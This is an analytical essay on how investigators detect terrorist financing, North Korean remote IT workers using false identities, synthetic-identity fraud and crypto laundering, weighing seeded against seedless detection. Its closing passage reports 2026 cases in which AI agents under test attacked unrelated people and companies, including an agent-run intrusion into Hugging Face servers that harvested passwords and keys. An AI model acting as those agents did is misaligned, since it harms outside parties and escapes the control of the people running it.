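Secrecy also distorts the record, but it is hard to tell in which direction. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and several widely used terrorism databases leave out foiled attacks. If many of the missing successes began with an intelligence lead, the true share of seeded finds is higher than it looks. On the other hand, SARs are confidential. An agent who learns about a customer from a SAR can subpoena his bank records and use them in court, so the public case may appear to begin with the subpoena. Bergen and colleagues describe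 a similar practice at the Drug Enforcement Administration, which trained some agents to hide that a case had started with an analysis of phone records.

Even with full access to the files, researchers would have to decide what counts as the first clue. David Headley, an American who helped plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, also plotted against the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* in 2009. The US government credited NSA surveillance with identifying him. Bergen and colleagues cite reports that the investigation began with his plans to meet two extremists whom the British were already watching. But people who knew him, including two of his wives, had been warning the authorities about him for years. If a bank had reported Headley early and the authorities had ignored the report too, a study of first clues would probably still have credited the British or the NSA.

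Matches are also easier to count than suspicions. The Dutch FIU can count its matches because each one links a bank's report to a police record of the same person, but an analyst's suspicion about a payment leaves no such record. FIUs do count the information they send one another without being asked. In fiscal 2024, FinCEN sent 212 of these "spontaneous disclosures" to foreign FIUs and received 1,028. These counts are only a rough measure of FIUs' own initiative, because they cover all crimes and an FIU may volunteer information because of a strange pattern, a bank's report or a name it already had.

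Publicised cases can also be skewed in the banks' favour. FinCEN gives awards to investigators who have made good use of bank reports, and in fiscal 2024 agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions in which they had reviewed 8,582 filings. These cases show that bank reports can be useful, but the agencies chose them because the reports had helped.

Finally, a bank's suspicion can turn into a seed. Suppose a bank reports a man only because his payments look strange, and the FBI investigates and finds that he is raising money for terrorists. A year later, the FBI searches for his account number and finds a report on a woman who has been sending him money. The official record would correctly show that a known suspect led the FBI to her, but he was known only because a bank had noticed him. If he leads the FBI to ten people, including her, the count is ten seeded finds and one seedless find,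 even though all eleven depended on the bank's report about him.

A better count would have to record both whether a bank filing exists and how the investigation began. The tax investigators already publish the share of their investigations that began with a bank filing. The FBI could publish the same figure for terrorism investigations, and note how many of those filings followed a subpoena, a news report or a tip.

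## Statistical models that look for unknown terrorists

The economist Steven Levitt worked with a banker to try to pick out terrorists among the customers of a large British bank, using the bank's own records. The banker goes by the name Ian Horsley in *SuperFreakonomics* (2009), Levitt's popular book with the journalist Stephen Dubner. Their website, Freakonomics, describes Horsley as working with Levitt "to develop an algorithm to catch terrorists". If the algorithm worked, it would be a strong counterexample to the claim that finding terrorists in financial data starts from a known suspect.

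### Thirty customers of a British bank

Horsley's job was to catch customers who were defrauding the bank. According to Folland's review of *SuperFreakonomics*, he used details from the bank's database, such as whether customers had opened their accounts with cash and which part of London they lived in. Horsley became so good at this that he tried the same approach on terrorism, and the London police took a close interest.

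He narrowed the bank's customers down to thirty suspects. His profile described a male student aged 26 to 35 who rented his home, owned a mobile phone and had a Muslim name. The student would have no savings account or life insurance, and would not withdraw cash from machines on Fridays. He also used other criteria, one of which Levitt and Dubner agreed not to print because it was so effective.

Some of this resembles the FBI's profile of the 9/11 hijackers, who also called themselves students and who, according to Dennis Lormel, opened no savings accounts. But Horsley used a statistical technique rather than a checklist. Folland compares it to multiple regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to produce a score. Nawaf al Hazmi had a savings account, which would have lowered his score in such a model but ruled him out entirely under a checklist based on Lormel's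 profile.

### Where the known terrorists came from

This kind of model doesn't need a known suspect to start from, but its training labels come from people the authorities have already caught or suspected. It therefore depends on earlier investigations, many of which probably began with an informant or an intelligence lead.

*Identifying Terrorists using Banking Data* (Levitt, 2012) presented the method in an economics journal. In the abstract, Levitt reports that many features of the bank's customers were strongly correlated with "terrorism-related activities". Having both an Islamic first name and an Islamic surname was among the strongest predictors. According to him, the "real key" was a pattern of banking behaviour he calls Variable Z, which dramatically improved the results. He claims that the model had substantial power to identify terrorists both within the sample and outside it.

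The abstract contains no error rates and does not explain how a customer was labelled a terrorist. Folland noticed that the book also doesn't explain how Horsley got his sample of known terrorists. He wondered whether Levitt and Dubner had been duped, but thought the story was probably solid, partly because Levitt is so good at this kind of statistics. Levitt's skill is a reason to take the study seriously, but it couldn't have corrected bad labels.

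The labels determine what the model learns. If they mark people convicted in court, the model learns what convicted terrorists have in common, but if they mark everyone the police arrested, including those later released, it partly learns whom the police tend to arrest. The two models might produce quite different lists.

The claim about out-of-sample power also depends on how Levitt divided the known cases. In an out-of-sample test, researchers build a model from some cases and try it on others that they held back. Suppose four members of one cell bank together, and two are used to build the model while the other two are held back. The model might recognise the second pair because they live in the same area and opened their accounts in the same way as the first. That would count as out-of-sample success, but it would be little evidence that the model could find a different cell. In a harder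 test, researchers would build the model from cases up to a certain year and try it on plots that came to light later.

### Would such a short list miss nearly everyone?

*SuperFreakonomics* uses the same imaginary 99% test as the earlier example. In a passage quoted in *Superfreakonomics om terrorism* (Gerson, 2010), Levitt and Dubner assume that Britain has 500 terrorists and calculate that the test would produce half a million false alarms, more than the authorities could handle. Horsley's list of thirty is short enough to avoid that problem.

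The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung objected in 2011 that the algorithm misses almost every terrorist. According to SourceWatch's wiki page on the book *SuperFreakonomics*, they argue that a high share of the people the algorithm flags are terrorists, but that it flags only 1% of the terrorists in the population. One per cent of 500 terrorists is five, which implies that about five of the thirty people on the list were involved in terrorism.

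The table compares the two methods, with an invented list of intermediate length between them.

| Method | People flagged | Terrorists found | Terrorists missed | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary 99% test | 500,495 | 495 | 5 | 500,000 | 0.1% |
| Longer list (invented) | 3,000 | 50 | 450 | 2,950 | 1.7% |
| Horsley's list | 30 | 5 | 495 | 25 | 17% |

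Gelman and Fung call this trade-off unavoidable, which is true for any one model. Lowering the score at which the model flags a customer will flag more terrorists and more innocent people. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, imagines a system that searches a trillion phone calls, emails and other events a year for ten real plots. It sends the police 27 million leads a day. An absurdly strict version would reduce that to 2,750 false alarms a day but would miss some of the ten plots. Reducing both kinds of error at once would require a better model or better data.

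The 1% figure probably understates Horsley's results, because the 500 terrorists would not all have used his bank. If the bank had a fifth of British adults as customers, it might have had about 100 of the terrorists, and five would be 5% of those. The figure of 500 is also only an assumption.

More importantly, a list can miss nearly everyone and still be very useful. The imaginary watchlist of 100 names described earlier missed 490 of 500 terrorists, and only one name in ten was right. Horsley's list would miss slightly more, but one name in six would be right, so it would be a better lead. The police could easily investigate the thirty people on it, then follow links from the five terrorists among them. Abbott Analytics (2010), a data-mining blog, quotes an analyst at the National Security Agency who would have accepted being right 1% of the time.

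The best length for the list depends on the cost of each kind of error. Parra-Arnau and Castelluccia propose a way to calculate this, in which an agency decides how many terrorists it wants to catch and then looks for the system that catches that many at the lowest total cost. But they used simplified examples because they had no accurate models of how terrorists behave.

### How would anyone know that five were terrorists?

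The case for Horsley's list therefore depends on whether the five were involved in terrorism, which is hard to establish from outside. The easiest check is to compare the thirty names with intelligence files. A match would be good evidence that the model works, provided the person wasn't in the training data, but it wouldn't be a new discovery. If a name is not in the files, only an investigation could show whether that person is a terrorist or an innocent student.

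Neither Levitt's abstract nor Folland's review reports an arrest or conviction that came from the list. Secrecy may partly explain this, and Folland thought that much of the information was probably classified. But there would also be none to report if the police had investigated all thirty people and found nothing.

A fair field test would cost fairly little because the list is so short. The bank could seal a dated copy of the thirty names and mix them with thirty other customers who fit the same general description. Investigators would then look into all sixty without knowing which names the model had chosen. It would be impressive if five of the model's thirty were terrorists and none of the other thirty were. A court could publish the totals years later without naming anyone or revealing Variable Z.

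### What Variable Z would have to do

Keeping Variable Z secret makes sense because a terrorist who knew the pattern could presumably avoid it. Terrorists who read *SuperFreakonomics*, whose subtitle includes "why suicide bombers should buy life insurance", can already avoid the insurance signal by buying a cheap policy.

But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the most important part of the study. Some invented numbers show how much the variable may matter. Suppose that 2 million of Britain's 50 million adults have an Islamic first name and surname, and that 400 of the 500 terrorists do. The name alone then raises the chance that a customer is a terrorist from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. If his age, sex, tenancy and lack of a savings account together multiply that chance by 12, it rises to about 1 in 400.

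To get from there to one in six, Variable Z would have to be about 80 times as common among terrorists as among other customers with the same profile. Few ordinary habits are likely to be that distinctive. Horsley may have found one, and the abstract does describe Variable Z as a pattern of behaviour, but the match could also be a coincidence. A researcher who searches thousands of possible patterns in a few dozen cases will find some that fit very well by chance, and only a strict out-of-sample test would expose them.

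It is also possible that the variable indirectly relies on known suspects, for example by tracking payments to a particular bookshop where they met. Levitt could settle the question without publishing the variable by letting a few vetted researchers test it on another bank's records.

### Names as a stand-in for religion

In the same invented example, the name is a strong predictor because a customer who has such a name is 20 times as likely to be a terrorist. Yet 4,999 of every 5,000 people with such a name are innocent. A bank that gave the name a large weight would subject 2 million customers to extra suspicion because of their presumed religion.

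A search for Islamic names would also overlook the 100 terrorists with other names. For example, it would not have picked out an account in the name of Richard Reid, the British man who failed to set off a bomb in his shoe. *SuperFreakonomics* uses him as an example of how much harm even an unsuccessful attack can do.

Even without names, the model might still select customers partly by religion. Friday is the day of communal prayer in Islam, so the feature about cash machines may partly pick out observant Muslims. Address can do the same if many of a bank's Muslim customers live in the same few areas, and so can occupation. The Dutch bank that tried machine learning dropped its model over a similar problem.

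Using names can also distort the next version of the model. Suppose a bank's Muslim and non-Muslim customers are equally likely to support terrorism, but the police investigate only the Muslims whom the model flags. Every new conviction will then be of a Muslim. When the bank adds those convictions to its training labels, names will look like even better predictors, although nothing about the customers has changed.

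### Bitcoin transfers before an attack

Unlike bank records, all Bitcoin transfers are public, so anyone can study them. *Coins for Bombs* (Amiram, Jørgensen and Rabetti, 2022) used them to test whether money moves in a recognisable way before a large terrorist attack.

They reasoned that anyone financing an attack would try to hide the money's origin by moving it repeatedly between wallets. Moving $10,000 a hundred times creates $1 million in transfers. An outsider might notice this extra traffic without knowing which wallets belonged to terrorists, so the method needs no seed.

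Amiram and colleagues collected 135.75 million transfers made between 2014 and 2019 by 342 Bitcoin services. They labelled each service by type of business: exchanges, gambling sites, "dark markets" that sell illegal goods, general payment services, and mixers, which shuffle customers' coins together to make them hard to trace. No label marked a wallet as belonging to a terrorist. The researchers then compared the transfers with the dates of 327 attacks prominent enough to have their own Wikipedia articles.

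The volume of transfers was about 9.5% above normal in the weeks before these attacks, mainly at mixers and unregulated exchanges. It was 28% above normal before 50 attacks outside the main conflict zones, many of them in Western Europe. There was no clear rise before thousands of smaller attacks, which would have needed little money. This fits the theory, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not link the extra transfers to any terrorist organisation.

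They next looked for a single service to train a model on. They focused on the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka in April 2019, which killed more than 250 people, because of rumours that Bitcoin had paid for them. Forty-eight of the 342 services had unusually large transfers around that time. One big market transaction explained 38 of them, and the timing ruled out another four. The researchers examined the remaining six and settled on a payment gateway, a company that lets online shops accept Bitcoin. Its balance had risen the day before the bombings and dropped sharply on the day itself.

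The best model in training was a random forest, which combined the votes of 500 decision trees. It used features of each of the gateway's transfers, such as the amount and how long the wallet involved had been active, to predict whether an attack would take place the next day. The researchers trained it on 21 attacks and tested it on nine others.

The random forest made no mistakes on the training data, but its balanced accuracy on the nine new attacks was 0.526. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for transfers made the day before an attack and one for all other transfers, so tossing a coin would score 0.5. Amiram and colleagues compare the result with 0.497 for always predicting no attack. But that strategy would score exactly 0.5, not 0.497, because it would be wrong about every transfer made the day before an attack and right about all the others.

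The model's two success rates show that it had learned little. It raised an alarm for 42% of the transfers made the day before an attack and 37% of the others. About 0.40% of all transfers in the test came the day before an attack, compared with about 0.46% of those that set off an alarm. Amiram and colleagues discuss the model's 63% sensitivity as success in detecting attacks, but their table gives the outcome being detected a frequency of 99.6%, so that outcome must be "no attack".

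Even this small improvement may not be real. It is based on only nine attacks, and the results for other kinds of service were scattered around 0.5 (0.534 for gambling sites, 0.500 for exchanges and 0.490 for general services). The researchers had also picked the gateway because of its activity around the time of the Sri Lanka bombings, and most of the roughly 370 unusual transfers the model flagged were from that event. Hank Asher had the same benefit of hindsight when he searched for the 9/11 hijackers.

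Even a perfect version of the model could predict only that an attack was coming the next day, not where it would happen or who would carry it out. Amiram and colleagues accept that agencies may need more than a day's warning. They think the model might improve if researchers could train it on transfers known to have paid for attacks, but someone would first have to identify the terrorists' wallets.

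### The National Research Council's verdict

The US National Research Council's 2008 report on privacy and counterterrorism concluded that identifying terrorists automatically, by any technique, is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable" as a goal for developers, according to a news summary relayed in Tunkelang's *NRC Report*. The committee is unlikely to have been hostile to technology, since its members included Cynthia Dwork, a Microsoft researcher, and Charles Vest, a former president of MIT.

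The conclusion may not apply to everything Levitt and Horsley were trying to do. Using a computer to decide who is a terrorist is different from using one to give the police thirty names to investigate, though the bank could still treat those thirty people as guilty.

Tunkelang was not persuaded that researchers should give up. He argued that low-tech methods also produce false positives and that the important questions are whether data mining works better than the alternatives and whether it is legal. This is a fair point. An informant may name nine innocent people for every terrorist, and few people would say the police should stop using informants. But investigators can ask an informant how he knows and check his story against other evidence. With a model, they can see only which features raised a customer's score, and they may already have seen those features in his account.

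The verdict is also 18 years old, and machine learning has improved enormously since then. Newer methods need fewer labelled cases because they can learn what ordinary customers do from millions of unlabelled accounts. But the council doubted data mining because people knew so little about the patterns that indicate terrorism, and a better algorithm does not increase the number of confirmed terrorists to learn from. A very good model of ordinary behaviour will find unusual customers, but as Jonas and Harper pointed out, most of them are unusual for innocent reasons.

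### Why the same methods catch stolen cards

Card companies routinely catch fraud with seedless detection. When a thief buys three televisions with a stolen card, software can block the fourth purchase without any prior information about him. Even Schneier, who thinks data mining is useless for finding terrorists, calls it "an excellent tool for finding stolen credit cards".

Part of the difference is the base rate. Suppose a test catches 90% of what it is looking for and wrongly flags one innocent case in 1,000. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 47% of the payments the test flags will be fraudulent. If one customer in 100,000 is a terrorist, fewer than 1% of the customers it flags will be terrorists.

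In practice, the test for terrorists would also be worse than the test for card fraud, because a card company has many more cases to learn from. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a company that handles 100 million payments a month has 100,000 frauds to study. It also finds out quickly when its model is wrong, because it can text cardholders to ask whether they made a payment, and most victims will report a theft that the software missed. If thieves change their methods, the company can retrain its model the following month.

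A bank looking for terrorists usually never learns whether it was right about a customer, and when it does, it may take years. So the Dutch bank's team had to judge its model by how many reports the bank filed, which measures how suspicious the analysts became. The bank also doesn't hear about most of the terrorists it misses, because nobody complains to it about them.

False alarms do more harm in counterterrorism than in card fraud, as critics often point out, but so do misses. Suppose that wrongly blocking a payment does £5 of harm and stopping a fraud saves £200. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 2.4%. If investigating an innocent person does £20,000 of harm and finding a terrorist is worth £1 million, investigating someone is worthwhile if the chance that they are a terrorist is above about 2%. These figures are invented, and it is hard to put a price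 on being wrongly suspected of terrorism. But they suggest that a model could be useful despite the harm its false alarms do. The bigger difficulty is finding customers who have even a 2% chance of being terrorists.

Card companies have another advantage, which would remain even if terrorists were common. The owner's past purchases show how a card is normally used, so the company can detect a thief who uses it differently. A terrorist usually owns his account and may have used it the same way since he opened it. Comparing his transactions with his own history will then reveal nothing unless he changes his behaviour, perhaps by emptying the account shortly before an attack.

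## Tracing people who use invented identities

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies and takes most of their pay. US sanctions bar American firms from doing business with North Koreans, so the workers apply under other people's names, some stolen and some rented from Americans. According to the Justice Department, the workers together earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for bodies such as the North Korean Ministry of Defense.

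An employer that screens such a worker against a sanctions list finds nothing, because the name belongs to an American with no connection to North Korea. The worker's real name may not appear on any account or in any personnel file. Investigators have still traced whole groups of these workers by starting from addresses, devices and payment accounts.

### The employee whose addresses did not agree

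In March 2020 a stranger on LinkedIn asked Christina Chapman, who was short of money, to be the American face of a company. She went on to run a laptop farm, a house full of computers that employers had sent to staff they believed lived there. She let workers abroad control the computers remotely, so that the workers appeared to be connecting from the United States. According to the Justice Department's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, the scheme affected more than 300 American companies.

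In a podcast episode, AARP's *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, Phoenix FBI agent Joe Hooper explained how the case began. A company reviewing its hiring noticed discrepancies in an employee's addresses. It looked him up on LinkedIn and found more than one profile, and the one connected to his job seemed superficial. The company told the FBI, which then obtained records showing that his equipment and a large amount of other equipment had gone to Chapman's address instead of the one he had given.

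The company's discovery was seedless, because it had no outside information about this employee. It suspected that the employee was fake, not that they were North Korean. Everything after that was seeded, because the agents searched delivery records for a particular address.

Two government agencies also caught applicants from the group on three occasions through their own checks. But most employers noticed nothing, and the scheme ran for about three years before agents searched Chapman's house in October 2023. It probably came to light because it involved so many employers. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of noticing a false worker and reporting him. With 300 companies, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If a terrorist cell uses four banks, each with the same 1% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 4%.

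### What connected one false worker to another

Chapman's address was the most obvious link, but her accounts were another. The workers checked stolen identities with an online background-check service, using an account in her name that she paid for with her own debit card. They used it to run more than 80 searches on 57 Americans. They looked up more than 1,700 people through a second service, paying from another account that she controlled. An investigator who found either account could use its search history as a list of names the workers might be using.

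The false names also linked jobs to one another, because the workers reused them. Prosecutors list 60 jobs that the workers did on laptops in Chapman's homes, and give an identity for 59 of them. Those 59 jobs involved only 34 identities. For example, "Daniel B." started two jobs on 31 October 2022 and a third three weeks later.

Most employers could not see this, since each had only its own records. But one company took on three of the workers in 2023, under three names and through three staffing companies. No single staffing company could have connected them, but the employer might have if it had compared the addresses their laptops went to.

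The government runs E-Verify, an online system that compares a new employee's details with Homeland Security and Social Security records. A stolen identity can pass because the details are real, and E-Verify cannot compare the photograph on a driving licence with the state's copy. But the government could see more than any single employer because E-Verify receives checks from many of them. The indictment lists six checks on "Jungwoo L." in a single day, which may be one employer trying repeatedly to submit the same form. It also lists 14 checks on "Lee Y." in 13 months. Contractors often change jobs, but that many checks would still have been a good reason to ask questions.

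Two of the identities turned up in new E-Verify checks in November 2023, after the search of Chapman's house. If the FBI had put the names on a watchlist, it might have caught those applications. But the listing would also have made life harder for the real "Marcus M." and "Dong C.", who were already victims of identity theft and might have needed a job themselves.

### Four workers at four companies

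An invented example shows how investigators can start with one worker and find others. Adam, Ben, Carl and Dean each work for a different company under a false name. As far as their employers know, no two of them have ever been in contact.

| Worker | Employer sends laptop to | Employer pays salary into |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 12 Elm Street | Account 4471 |
| Ben | 12 Elm Street | Account 8820 |
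| Carl | 90 Lake Road | Account 8820 |
| Dean | 31 Mill Lane | Account 8820 |

Adam's employer becomes suspicious and reports him. His name doesn't identify him, because the real Adam is a teacher in Ohio who has never heard of the company. But the FBI can ask courier firms what else they have delivered to 12 Elm Street, and it finds that they delivered Ben's laptop there. Ben's employer says that it pays him into account 8820. The bank's records show two other companies paying wages into that account, and these companies identify Carl and Dean. Adam shares no address or account with Carl or Dean, so the FBI could not have found them without first finding Ben.

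The strength of each link depends on the item shared. Adam and Ben may just be flatmates, and if 12 Elm Street is a block of 200 flats, the shared address means very little. Account 8820 is a much stronger link if it belongs to one person than if it belongs to a payroll company with thousands of clients.

A courier could also run this search without Adam, by looking for private houses that receive laptops from many employers under many names. Suppose it delivers 100,000 work laptops a year, and 100 of them go to five laptop farms, 20 to each. If ten shared houses and small offices also receive at least ten laptops each, a rule that flags every address with ten or more would flag 15 addresses, five of them farms, which is very good for a seedless search. But the FBI seized about 137 laptops from 21 premises in June 2025, an average of six or seven, so a threshold of ten would probably miss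 many real farms, while a lower one would flag more families and flatmates.

### Helpers with real names

The workers needed people in the United States to do anything they could not do through a screen, and an AI agent with a false identity would need the same help. For example, someone had to receive the laptop, and some employers required a drug test. The Justice Department announced in November 2025 that two men in Georgia had taken drug tests on behalf of workers overseas. Those two and a third man had lent the workers their identities and kept laptops at home. One of the three, a serving soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the other two received less than $5,000 each.

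Minh Vong, a Maryland man, attended the job interview himself. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, he showed his own driving licence and passport to the head of a Virginia technology company during a video call. The company hired him to work on software for the Federal Aviation Administration, and a man in China did the work. At least 13 companies paid Vong more than $970,000 in total between 2021 and 2024. A better identity check would not have stopped him, because the identity was his own. The company might have caught him by checking his CV, which falsely claimed a degree and 16 years of experience.

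Helpers are easier to trace than the workers because they have real names and homes, and often their own bank accounts. Chapman forged signatures on pay cheques made out to other people and deposited them at her own bank. A bank could find this odd without knowing anything about North Korea, but in Hooper's account, the complaint that led to Chapman came from an employer.

Governments can also put known helpers on a watchlist. BeInCrypto reported in March 2026 that the US had sanctioned several people accused of handling the workers' money, including a company head who had reportedly converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans. Banks can now screen for these people by name, but they still cannot screen for the workers.

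One helper may lead investigators to another group. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold identities to overseas workers and managed as many as 871 identities, according to the Justice Department. In the autumn of 2023, a customer unhappy with Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia told him to send a computer to Chapman's farm in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports that agents seized more than 90 laptops from her home that October. If that computer was among them, its delivery record would have connected the two businesses. Prosecutors have not said whether they made the connection this way, but the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* mentions evidence that some workers used both Didenko's and Chapman's services.

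### Where the first lead came from

Two other helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were part of a scheme that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 companies. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes how they set up shell companies with no staff or business of their own. Employers paid millions of dollars into these companies' accounts. An investigator who knew about one false worker could therefore have asked the bank who else was paying the same shell company. At least five helpers also kept hundreds of laptops in their homes, which gave investigators delivery addresses to search.

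The Justice Department does not say what first drew attention to the Wangs or to Vong. It may have been an employer's complaint, a bank's SAR, an intelligence report or a lead from an earlier case. Investigators could have used each Wang address or account to find the next worker, but without knowing how they found the first, we can't tell from the Wang case whether detection needs a known suspect.

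A worker may expose himself by stealing from his employer. In a Georgia case, prosecutors allege that two North Koreans stole cryptocurrency worth about $915,000 from the companies that employed them. A company that loses that much will presumably investigate whoever had access to the money. A job reference can also be a seed, since one of the two had recommended a colleague, "Peter Xiao", who prosecutors say was another North Korean.

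Employers can also look for false workers who have not stolen anything. The FBI has warned them about several logins to one account within a short time from internet addresses in different countries, according to ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises as fake North Korean IT workers wreak*. Employers can check for this without having a name to search for, and few employees travel between countries that quickly, though privacy software can make it look as if they have. Banks have a weaker sign. ProSight's *How Banks Can Do More to Stop the North Korean IT Worker* recommends watching for frequent transfers through payment platforms to accounts in China, but this would also flag many people with relatives or suppliers there.

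So investigators can have starting points even without a real name. Once they have exposed one worker, they may have his delivery address, his payout account and his helper. But somebody has to expose that first worker. In the only case here with a published account of how it began, an employer noticed something odd.

### Following money from a known wallet

Some employers pay remote workers in cryptocurrency. A wallet controls one or more addresses, which work roughly like account numbers. Payments between addresses are usually public, like the Bitcoin transfers that Amiram and colleagues studied, but the owners' names are not. Investigators start tracing from a wallet they have already tied to a suspect.

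Suppose investigators know that a wallet belongs to a sanctioned North Korean official. The public record shows that it received $40,000 from a single address, which had collected the money over two months from eight others. Each of the eight received $2,500 at the end of each month, which looks like a salary.

Investigators now want to know who paid the salaries and who received them. The payments came from an exchange, a company that holds and trades cryptocurrency for customers. The exchange's private records show that eight software companies sent the money, and each company can look up the employee it thought it was paying. Starting from one official, the investigators have traced eight false workers without knowing any of their names.

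They can also follow the money forward. If the official sends some of it to an exchange to turn it into dollars, the exchange should know which customer owns the receiving account. This is often where they can first link an address to a person, because the exchange will usually have a copy of an identity document, a phone number and a record of the devices that logged in.

Investigators can speed up the search by grouping addresses that seem to belong to one owner. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once, and normally only someone who holds the keys to all of them can make it. If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, all three probably have the same owner. Networks such as Ethereum do not normally combine addresses this way, so investigators rely on less direct evidence, such as several addresses that always forward their money to the same place.

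The US government used much the same approach in trying to seize $7.74 million in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered* (2025) alleges that workers moved their salaries through accounts in fictitious names and sent the money to North Korea, sometimes through two men, Sim Hyon Sop and Kim Sang Man. TRM Labs' *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $7.7 Million in Cryptocurrency*, a summary by a company that sells tracing software, adds that Sim's wallet received more than $24 million between August 2021 and March 2023, mostly from Kim's accounts. Investigators traced more than 84 exchange accounts linked to the network.

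The exchanges' login records were more useful than their customer records. Kim had opened his accounts with forged Russian documents, and other accounts in the network also had false owners. The login records showed devices with their language set to Korean connecting from Russia and the United Arab Emirates, and the same devices using accounts in different names. A device that has logged in under several names is a good seed even if all the names are invented.

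Much of this probably started with Sim. The government had first frozen the money in connection with his indictment in April 2023, and it sanctioned Kim a month after Sim. That order is consistent with investigators working outward from a known official, although the published accounts do not explain how investigators first identified Sim's wallet.

### How tracing can pick out the wrong person

Grouping addresses is risky because one mistake can affect a whole group. If each decision to join two addresses is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a group that needs 200 such decisions has only about a 13% chance of having no errors. A wrong decision may add one stray address, or it may merge two large groups and make an unrelated person appear to own everything in both. Mixers can cause this error because they combine payments from customers' addresses in one transaction, even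 though those addresses have no common owner.

Exchanges also make tracing harder because they usually pay withdrawals from a pool shared by all customers. If a customer deposits $1,000 and later withdraws it, an investigator who follows the public record through that pool may end up with a different customer. The investigator needs the exchange's own records to match the deposit to the withdrawal.

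Even when investigators trace the money along the right path, it can be unclear how much of a payment is suspect. Suppose a shopkeeper's wallet holds $9,000 from ordinary customers and receives $1,000 from a North Korean worker. She then sends $1,000 to her landlord. Depending on the accounting rule, $1,000, $100 or none of the landlord's payment is suspect. The rule may be reasonable for deciding how much to seize, but it does not show that the shopkeeper or her landlord knew about the worker.

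Courts do not always test whether the tracing is correct. In *United States of America v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government won the forfeiture of 279 accounts that it linked to alleged North Korean hacks. It won by default, meaning that nobody successfully contested the forfeiture. North Korean hackers would be unlikely to contest it, but an innocent owner overseas might not either, because he may not know about the case or be able to afford a lawyer. The judgment is therefore weaker evidence that the tracing was correct than a win at a contested trial would have been.

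### Borrowers who do not exist

The North Korean workers mostly used the identities of real people. In synthetic identity fraud, a criminal combines real and invented details into a new identity, such as a child's Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth. The criminal applies for credit under this identity and repays small loans until the invented person looks like a reliable customer, then borrows as much as possible and stops paying.

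No watchlist contains someone who has just been invented, so lenders have to examine the identity itself, for example by checking whether its parts belong together. Since 2020 the Social Security Administration has let banks ask, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match its records. This should catch the child's number paired with a made-up name, but it would not have caught Vong or "Daniel B.", whose details belonged together.

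Lenders can also look for a history that is too short. A man of 45 who first borrowed money last year and has never had a phone contract or an earlier address may be synthetic. He may also have recently immigrated, or have left the family finances to his wife until they divorced. Shared details help to separate these cases, as they did with the laptop farms. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 500 are synthetic:

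| Test | Synthetic applicants flagged | Genuine applicants flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 400 | 4,000 | 9% |
| Short history, and phone number shared with other applicants | 300 | 40 | 88% |

The figures are invented, but the second test is much better for a reason that holds in real cases. A criminal who invents many identities has to answer calls for all of them, and it is cheaper to use one phone. The lender doesn't need a prior suspect, only enough applicants to compare. The base rate in this example, one in 200, is far higher than the rate for terrorists.

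Actual detection may be much worse. In 2019, the Federal Reserve cited an estimate by ID Analytics, a fraud-detection firm, that ordinary fraud models failed to flag 85% to 95% of applicants who were probably synthetic. But ID Analytics had an alternative model to sell, and the estimate relied on its own judgement of which applicants were probably synthetic, not on confirmed cases.

Nobody has a dependable figure for how often this fraud is discovered only after a default. When an invented person stops paying, no cardholder complains, and the lender may conclude that an ordinary customer has run out of money. Suppose the 200 synthetic borrowers whom the better test missed all default, and the lender recognises 50 of them as fraud. Its records will show 350 cases, 300 of which it caught in advance, so it will think it catches 86% when it actually catches 60%. If it trains its next model on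 those records, the model will learn from the other 150 to classify synthetic borrowers as ordinary people who fell behind.

For the 50 that the lender does recognise, the default gives it a starting point, as the complaint about Chapman's employee did for investigators. The lender can use the phone number and address on the account as seeds to find other customers who share them, before those customers default too. The lender has a reason to investigate because it has lost money. An employer may have no such reason if a worker using a false identity does the job well, and some of the North Koreans kept their jobs for years.

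## How unauthorised AI agents came to light in 2026

Investigators could trace the North Korean workers only after somebody had exposed one of them, and the same would be true of an AI actor. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that AI agents in their tests had attacked, or tried to attack, people and companies unconnected to the tests. All three published accounts of how they found out.

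The incidents provide little evidence of how quickly anyone would notice an agent elsewhere. The agents were taking tests, and the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests kept detailed records of what the agents did. An agent running on a rented server for somebody who keeps no records could do the same things and be discovered much later, or never. The incidents are more useful for showing what people noticed and what they could match it against.

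### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, an intruder took control of some of its servers and collected passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company's monitoring software caught the intrusion by connecting several security signals. The company then used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, though it did not know which model they used. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

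Hugging Face had no prior information about the intruder, so this was a seedless find. It was also fairly quick, because the agents had first run commands on the company's servers on 11 July, five days before the announcement.

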